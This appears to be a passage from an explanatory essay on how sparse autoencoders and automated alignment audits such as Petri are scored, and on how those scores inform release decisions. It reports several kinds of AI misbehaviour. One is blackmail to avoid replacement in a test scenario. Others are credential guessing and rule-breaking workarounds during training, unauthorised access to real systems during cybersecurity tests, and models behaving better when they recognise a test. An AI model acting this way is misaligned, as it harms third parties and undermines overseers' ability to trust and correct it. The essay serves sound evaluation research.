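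Later researchers mostly compared methods on two axes. One is L0, the average number of features active at once. Researchers usually train autoencoders to reduce the sum of the features' strengths instead, because gradient descent can't reduce a count directly. The other axis is reconstruction quality, which they measure by squared error or by loss recovered. To calculate loss recovered, they run the language model with the reconstruction in place of its own activations and measure its next-token prediction loss. If this loss is normally 3.0, rises to 5.0 when they replace the activations with zeros, and is 3.1 with the reconstruction, the autoencoder has recovered 1.9 of the 2.0 increase, or 95%.

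Rajamanoharan and colleagues presented their gated autoencoder in these terms. The autoencoder computes separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is, and the penalty applies only to the first computation, which removes the shrinkage. On models with up to 7 billion weights, it needed about half as many active features for similar reconstruction quality. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) list ten such variants and write that the designers mostly aimed for better reconstruction at a given sparsity.

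Researchers had thus come to use a training loss as the evidence that one method was better than another, as they already had with perplexity. But perplexity measures prediction, which is the purpose of a language model, while a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations only as a means of finding interpretable features.

### The evidence at the time

Bricken and colleagues did check whether their features made sense. One of them rated features and neurons without knowing which were which, looking separately at texts that activated each one weakly and strongly. He scored 412 such groups of texts. The median score was 0 for neurons, meaning that he couldn't form a hypothesis about them, and 12 for features. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

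They also used automated explanation scores, which work like this:

1. A language model reads examples of text on which a feature fires and writes a short description of the feature.
2. A language model that sees only the description predicts where the feature will fire in new text.
3. The score measures how well the predictions match the feature's real activity.

Anthropic's Claude predicted features significantly better than neurons. It also used the descriptions to guess which next tokens a feature or neuron makes more likely, and was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance. As a control, the researchers trained an autoencoder on the language model with its weights shuffled. Many of the autoencoder's features responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others.

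This was good evidence that features are easier to understand than neurons. It didn't show that autoencoders with lower loss have better features, which researchers assumed when they ranked methods by sparsity and reconstruction. Researchers still needed to compare many autoencoders to see whether those that did better on both measures also had more understandable or more useful features. This would be the equivalent of medicine's trial-level association.

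In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a small double-blind study in which people rated features from gated and ordinary autoencoders. Gated autoencoders did much better on the standard measures of reconstruction and sparsity, but the raters found the features similarly interpretable. A study of that size couldn't establish that either kind was more interpretable.

### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues supplied much of the missing comparison in 2025. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven types on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, and scored each autoencoder on eight measures. The autoencoders had 4,000 to 65,000 features and an L0 between 20 and 1,000.

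| Measure | What it tests |
| --- | --- |
| Loss recovered | Whether the language model still predicts text well with the reconstruction |
| Automated explanation | Whether a judge model can tell from a description when a feature fires |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features are enough to classify text, for example by language or sentiment |
| Absorption | Whether general features have gaps, as in the pig example |
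| RAVEL | Whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of biology but leaves other knowledge intact |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the features for one category harms only the classifier for that category |

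The rankings changed with the measure. When fewer than 100 features were active, BatchTopK autoencoders reconstructed best and Matryoshka autoencoders ranked fifth of seven. But in the usual range of sparsity, Matryoshka autoencoders did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. They learn broad and narrow features at the same time in a nested hierarchy, which probably keeps narrow features from activating in place of broad ones. A researcher who chose by reconstruction and sparsity alone would have rejected the design. Gated autoencoders scored better than p-anneal autoencoders on loss recovered but worse on absorption.

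Adding features had a similar effect. Larger autoencoders generally scored better on loss recovered and automated explanation, but absorption got worse in every type of autoencoder (only slightly in Matryoshka).

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that gains on the usual proxies "do not reliably translate to better practical performance" and call good reconstruction at a given sparsity necessary but not sufficient. Their own measures are also limited to concepts for which labelled data exist, a small part of what a language model represents. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR also disappeared on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents the concepts poorly.

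### Comparisons with simpler methods

SAEBench mainly compares autoencoders with one another. To find out whether the best ones are useful, researchers also had to compare them with other tools for the same task. The usual comparison is with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a concept directly from the activations.

In a 2025 progress update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained classifiers on some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and tested them on others. They expected a classifier based on a few autoencoder features to work better on new jailbreaks, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental details of the training examples.

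Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. One with about 20 features could, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse, which suggests that the reconstructions had lost information about harmful intent. Squared error measures only how much of the activations is missing, so a reconstruction can have a low error and still lose information that someone needs.

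In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers under difficult conditions such as scarce data and wrong labels. Autoencoders sometimes did best on single datasets, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team warned that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks they care about. The two projects weren't fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

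Smith and colleagues decided to give research on autoencoders a lower priority. They still think future work on them is valuable, but want it to "focus much less on hill-climbing" on reconstruction and sparsity and more on why autoencoders fail at practical tasks.

### Random baselines and an audit of the benchmark

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested the standard measures, reconstruction and sparsity, on artificial activations whose true features were known. The activations were built from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. At the same target sparsity, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. However, one type, TopK, recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. Reconstruction and sparsity therefore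 couldn't distinguish between autoencoders that differed greatly in how many true features they found. The experiment assumes that features occur independently, which they don't in real text.

For real language models, where nobody knows the true features, the team compared trained autoencoders with versions that were partly random. One version kept its decoder directions fixed at random values, and another did the same with its encoder. A milder version could adjust its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table shows the main comparison, which uses this mildest version.

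| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated explanation | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The mild version is less random than it sounds. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any target, because directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The stricter versions did clearly worse on some measures, scoring about 0.6 on both variance explained and RAVEL. But on sparse probing, an autoencoder with a completely random decoder matched the trained one at one level of sparsity (0.70 each). With tens of thousands of features, some will fit any given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not of autoencoders.

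*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits SAEBench, which Chanin helped build, and recommends dropping SCR and TPP. With 500 features deleted, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. Chanin also built a perfect autoencoder for artificial data from the true features, and SCR at its standard setting ranked it below 11 of 35 trained ones.

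This weakens the case for Matryoshka, which had ranked first on five measures, including SCR and TPP. Its results on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing still stand, as does the reversal between the gated and p-anneal types, though Chanin didn't audit the absorption measure.

Sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five was the most reliable alternative Chanin tested. Even so, when he compared four closely related Matryoshka variants, only seven of 34 measures carried a signal he could confidently distinguish from chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Squared error separated the variants most steadily and clearly. This helps explain why researchers kept using it, but Chanin points out that a perfectly repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing.

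Automated explanation scores are hard to interpret for other reasons. SAEBench gives its judge model 14 texts per feature, ten chosen at random and four that activate the feature. Most features rarely fire, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right about 71% of the time. The 84% that Chanin measured for a widely used autoencoder is only about 13 points higher. Smith and colleagues add that averaging over randomly chosen features can mislead, because a feature that fires constantly and makes no sense counts no more than one that hardly ever fires. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in these scores to choices in the scoring procedure.

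Other researchers have looked for better tests. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses images with labelled concepts to check whether a metric distinguishes trained autoencoders from an untrained one and from random activations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that autoencoders contain duplicate features and features with several hidden meanings.

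### Discovery and faulty training runs

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher and co-author of SAEBench, disputes what the probing experiments show. He argues that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into understandable features might not give better classifiers than a linear probe. A probe learns from labelled examples of the exact concept its developers want, whereas an autoencoder learns without labels. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that he would have accepted a slightly worse result, but that such a large gap suggests the autoencoder failed to find the right concept. He agreed that most of the interesting applications so far are in discovery, where researchers don't yet know what they are looking for.

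In the DeepMind project, for example, the team used autoencoder features to discover that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and corrected this before comparing classifiers. The correction probably helped the linear probes, which might otherwise have learned the formatting. But Kantamneni and colleagues found such flaws about as well with simpler methods, so researchers still need to show that autoencoders have an advantage in discovery too.

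Marks sees more promise in removing a known but unwanted cue when no labelled data isolate it. He and others had used autoencoder features to stop a profession classifier from relying on gender, but deleting gendered words was later found to work well on that task too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought and is now less confident that the method will work on more complicated ones. He still argues that interpretability could in principle solve this kind of problem and that almost no other technique could.

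Reconstruction error and L0 remain useful as development checks. An autoencoder that reconstructs badly has lost much of what it was supposed to explain, and one with hundreds of features active at once gives a person too much to read. Bricken and colleagues also found it extremely useful to count the features that ever fired, since a training run can leave many of them permanently inactive. In their main set, 168 of the 4,096 features never fired on 100 million examples.

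## Automated alignment audits: scores that inform release decisions

Judge models were first used to score single answers. AI companies now also use them to score long simulated conversations in which another model tries to draw out bad behaviour from the model being tested, such as lying to a user or helping with a crime. This is called an automated alignment audit. Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

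Researchers used to build alignment tests by hand. To find out whether a model would blackmail someone to protect its goals, they had to invent a company, write its emails, build working tools, run the model and read the results. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that automates most of this work. Anthropic offered it as a quick way to explore hypotheses about a model's behaviour, with scores mainly to help researchers find the transcripts worth reading. Within a year, Anthropic was quoting its audit scores in product announcements and using them to argue that its models were safe to release.

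### From one transcript to a score

An audit uses three models. The target is the model under test, the auditor plays everyone else in the scenario, and the judge reads the transcript afterwards.

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of the situation to test.
2. The auditor plans the scenario, writes the target's standing instructions and invents tools for it, such as an email account.
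3. The auditor talks to the target as a user would, and makes up a result whenever the target uses a tool. It can also go back to an earlier point and try something else.
4. The judge rates the target's behaviour on a list of dimensions, such as deception and sycophancy (excessive praise or agreement).

In one of Anthropic's scenarios, the target model works for a fictional company and has to summarise documents for a meeting. Evidence that the company has done something wrong is buried in the files. The target might write the summary, raise the matter with the user, or try to report the company to outsiders. Anthropic generally doesn't want current models to report to outsiders, because they often misunderstand what they see and could leak private information.

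Suppose the judge gives this transcript 4 out of 10 for unprompted initiative. If 1 is the lowest rating, this becomes (4 − 1)/9, or 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seeds with two auditors, producing 362 transcripts for each target. Three judges, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored every transcript, so each target's average on a dimension comes from 1,086 scores. If all three judges gave this transcript 0.33, it would add 0.0009 to the average.

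These averages mean little in isolation. Suppose 20 of the 181 seeds give the target an opportunity to deceive someone, and the target gets the maximum score of 1 on half of them and zero on all the other seeds. Its average is 10/181, or 0.055. If 40 of the 181 seeds gave it that opportunity, the same tendency to lie would produce an average of 0.11. Anthropic says that the absolute values depend on a largely arbitrary mix of seeds and that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. Ten transcripts scored 0.1 also add as much to the average as one scored 1.0, though one flagrant deception may matter more than ten evasive answers.

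Petri scores are comparable only if the seeds, auditor and judge stay the same. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version, in which users choose a model for each role. Two laboratories' scores can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the target model, as BLEU scores do when researchers use different settings.

### Checks against human readers

Neither of Anthropic's posts on Petri reports how often Petri's judge models agree with people. The company advises users to read transcripts carefully as well as tracking the scores. The closest published figure comes from Bloom, a related Anthropic tool from December 2025 that tests one chosen behaviour at a time. Its developers labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared the labels with scores from several judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation, at 0.86, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. These correlations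 show good agreement on single transcripts, but the sample is small and the labellers had built the tool.

For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety and capability report released with the model, experts read hundreds of transcripts out of tens of thousands. That should catch gross errors by the judge, but it doesn't measure how often the judge is wrong. The card also reports a test of self-preference, in which Mythos 5.1 was slightly less strict with transcripts when told they came from Claude. Anthropic had not seen this bias in a model since Claude Opus 4.7.

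An audit score may not measure the intended trait even if the judge reads every transcript perfectly. Anthropic tested this by changing one element at a time in the scenario about company wrongdoing. In the original version, Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.8 for whistleblowing and GPT-5 about 0.25. Removing the instructions that gave the model freedom to act on its own lowered the scores most, to under 0.05 for GPT-5. But some models tried to report companies even for plainly harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm. If so, the score partly measures how a model continues that kind of story.

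### The score's place in release decisions

Anthropic's first Petri results covered 14 models and 111 seeds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below GPT-5's. The company called the evaluation "both very provisional and extremely valuable". Anthropic says it has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since then.

Audit results soon appeared in marketing too. Anthropic included a chart of overall misaligned behaviour when it launched Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company called its automated behavioural audit its most comprehensive alignment test and said that Opus 5.5 had achieved the best scores of any model to date. Franzen (2026) reported the results in VentureBeat, in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, writing that the model did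 better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure.

A worse score doesn't automatically stop a release, however. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions based on some 2,100 scenarios and had a judge score each session on several dozen dimensions. The model did slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5, which was already on sale, and Anthropic released it anyway. Opus 5.5 later got the best score ever recorded, but that didn't make Anthropic much more confident. The model's *System Card* (2026) leaves the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low", the same level as for Mythos 5.1.

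Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also uses the audit to argue that the company's models are very unlikely to have a severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed. The audit is part of the alignment assessment, which is one of four supports for this claim. The others are experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, and an analysis of how the company actually trained the models. Separate claims concern how much harm a misaligned model could do and whether safeguards would limit it.

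This makes it hard to say how much the audit score matters. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, which covers Anthropic's next release, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the company's judgements about risk thresholds as "ultimately a function of vibes", because it gathers a lot of data and then decides. He thinks most of the decisions are good and tentatively agrees that misalignment risk is low, but he wants to know what result on the biology tests would have crossed the threshold. One could ask the same about the audit, since a slight regression evidently doesn't reach whatever limit Anthropic has in mind.

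OpenAI provides a clearer example of alignment tests blocking a release. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

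Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. If a model deceives a simulated user, developers know it can deceive and can read the transcript to see what happened. A clean audit could mean that the model is safe, the scenarios missed the problem, or the model behaved well because it recognised a test.

### Overlap between auditing and training

An audit would be much less informative if developers trained the model on the audit's scenarios with the same judge. Anthropic says in the Mythos 5.1 card that it tries to minimise such overlap. It says that, except where noted, its alignment evaluations don't share tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs with training, and that many cover behaviours that training doesn't directly target.

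The wording implies that others cover behaviours that training does target. This is reasonable, since developers should train models not to deceive people and then check whether the training worked. But it isn't clear from the statement whether the same underlying models act as judges in both training and the audit. If they do, training could teach a model to satisfy preferences peculiar to those judges, and the audit would score it too highly even on new scenarios. Translation researchers saw this kind of metric interference at WMT 2025.

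Anthropic also ran alignment tests throughout the later stages of training, including on unfinished versions of the model. If its developers used the results to decide which changes to keep, the tests acted as a weak training signal, as any development check would, no matter how carefully the company kept the test prompts out of the training data.

Developers also use the problems they find to change later training. During reinforcement learning for Mythos 5.1, some computer-use tasks showed the model a login screen but gave it no password, so guessing one could earn a reward. Anthropic built a test from tasks that had not shown this flaw in training. All its production models tried to guess credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 attempted more serious workarounds in about 20% of runs. The company then audited its computer-use tasks and found that around half encouraged or allowed cheating.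 It dropped these from future training until it could improve them and added tasks that discourage cheating. Later models should do better on the test, but developers would need a different one to find out whether the models have become less inclined to break rules in general.

Although a fixed test set makes comparisons between models fairer, the same card shows that it can miss behaviour that only newer tasks bring out. An automated classifier looked for misuse of credentials in training episodes. On a set of older tasks, which Anthropic kept constant to compare models, the classifier flagged fewer than 0.01% of each model's episodes and none of Mythos 5.1's. Over Mythos 5.1's full training mix, which included newer tasks, it flagged 0.43% of episodes.

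Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less informative, so it also matters what else developers grade. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report disclosed that training had exposed models' written reasoning to grading.

AI agents now optimise alignment scores directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If these results carry over to large models, developers will be able to lower a known score quickly and cheaply.

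That makes the quality of the score more important, because an agent that tries many methods and keeps the highest-scoring one will find methods that exploit errors in the score as well as real improvements. The title limits the claim to well-characterised failures, for which someone has already worked out what to measure. Agents' weak results on TASTE's research proposals suggest that they would be less help with deciding what to measure next.

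### Safety scores and general capability

A safety score can also rise because models have become more capable in general. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues tested how common this is. For many models, they combined results on standard capability benchmarks into one capability score per model, using principal component analysis, which finds the combination of results that best accounts for the differences between models. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with this capability score.

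Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. These included TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and MT-Bench, which developers had used to measure alignment with human preferences. Scores on such benchmarks would probably improve with the next larger model even if nobody worked on safety, so Ren and colleagues warned that companies could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress. They wanted safety researchers to concentrate on measures that don't improve automatically with scale.

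A benchmark with a strong correlation can still be useful, because a model that makes fewer factual errors is safer in some uses, whatever caused the improvement. The correlation matters when someone offers the score as evidence that a safety method worked.

Petri's scores seem to measure more than capability. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 mini had about the same misaligned-behaviour score as the larger GPT-5 (both near 0.15), while Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of its time, was among the worst at over 0.4. Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5 in most tests and scored better on the audit, though slightly worse than Opus 5. Audit scores and capability are harder to separate over longer periods. *Petri 2.0* found that newer models improved on most dimensions, but those models had both more capability and more safety training.

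A high overall score can also hide a weakness that another test reveals. Opus 5.5 had the best audit results to date, but in Anthropic's separate tests of misuse by people running coding and computer-use agents, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. It also helped most often with legitimate security work, so it may refuse less often in general. These tests left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products.

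### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better in an audit than in real use if it can tell the two apart. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the role of an email agent that learned it was about to be replaced and had material to blackmail the executive responsible. They told it to consider first whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested.

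This doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour. The model sorted the runs itself, and whatever made some look artificial may also have made blackmail less likely. Anthropic's researchers ran a more direct experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they suppressed patterns in the model's internal activations that they associated with recognising tests, misaligned behaviour increased somewhat in some settings. Anthropic admitted that Sonnet 4.5's good Petri score was harder to compare with other models' scores because the model often speculated about being tested.

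Petri's developers tried to make the scenarios more convincing in version 2.0. They distinguish two kinds of giveaway. Some come from the situation, such as an unusual degree of authority or access to secrets, and removing them would defeat the purpose of the test. Others are avoidable, such as a user who behaves implausibly or a tool that returns inconsistent results. They rewrote the seeds to be more concrete and added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and triggers a rewrite if the move looks unrealistic.

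| Change to Petri | Median fall in stated test recognition, Claude models |
| --- | --- |
| Rewritten seeds | 21.7% |
| Realism classifier | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

Rates of misaligned behaviour stayed roughly the same for most models. This is mildly reassuring, because if models had been behaving well only when they recognised a test, halving recognition should have increased misaligned behaviour. But the table counts only cases in which a model wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic expects unstated recognition to fall as well but has no concrete evidence of how much, and its analysis of Mythos 5.1's internal activations found signs of test recognition that the model hadn't stated.

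Making the tests more realistic also made some of them less sensitive. Several models now took less unprompted initiative. After reading the transcripts, the developers thought this was likely because some models never noticed the opportunities to misbehave, which had been moved later in the conversation and surrounded with ordinary material. A lower score could therefore simply mean that the model had missed those opportunities.

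Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If so, audits would understate the risk of every model, especially that of the models best at recognising tests. This could distort the comparisons between models that the scores are meant to support.

### Failures the audits missed

Real incidents are the closest thing to an outcome that an audit can be validated against. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

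In this case, the models did real harm in what they had been told was a simulation. A fully simulated scenario can't easily test for this. Researchers usually worry about the opposite problem, that a model will behave well because it thinks it is being tested.

Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts and a fourth in a set the scan had missed. It then ran a first pass over 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found nothing else as serious. In the Mythos 5.1 card, the company says its internal evaluations hadn't caught these incidents, or a milder one in which an outside partner saw Fable 5.1 read files beyond its test environment. The company now rates the risk of catastrophic misalignment as low instead of very low because the incidents made it less certain.

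The company has since added measures of related behaviour to the audit. The Opus 5.5 audit also included longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. The Mythos 5.1 card had described coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together as limited.

Some gaps would remain with any number of scenarios. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 sessions, there is only about a one in three chance that it will appear in an audit of 4,100 sessions. If it never appears, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,400, at the usual 95% confidence level. These figures assume the sessions are a random sample of real use, but audits deliberately concentrate on difficult situations. They may therefore find rare behaviour more readily than random sampling would, but only in situations someone thought to include.

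As an experiment, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to many internal discussions and asked it to review the alignment section of the system card. The model wrote that the section was accurate and candid, but that its list of blind spots omitted the thin coverage of some rare, serious behaviours. The company replied that no feasible number of investigations would be enough for behaviours this rare, and called this an inherent limitation of behavioural evaluations.

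### Outside evaluators

Anthropic wrote the scenarios, chose the judge, ran the audit and decided what to publish. Outsiders can check some of this, depending on their access. In its announcement of Opus 5.5, Anthropic says that METR, the nonprofit evaluator, tested the model before release, and gives the audit result in the next sentence. But METR (2026) studied whether the model would speed up AI research, using five tasks and ten working days of access. METR states in its summary that it didn't assess particular alignment properties. Anthropic could also review and edit the text before METR signed off on it.

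METR has separately reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) drew on an unredacted version of the company's report on Claude Opus 4.6. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the reasoning but not rerun the tests behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

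In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

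Embedded evaluators with enough access could answer questions that a published score leaves open. They could compare the audit's prompts and judges with those used in training, read a random sample of transcripts to estimate the judges' error rates, and see which results the company considered before a release. They could also write scenarios that the developers haven't seen and keep them out of later training.
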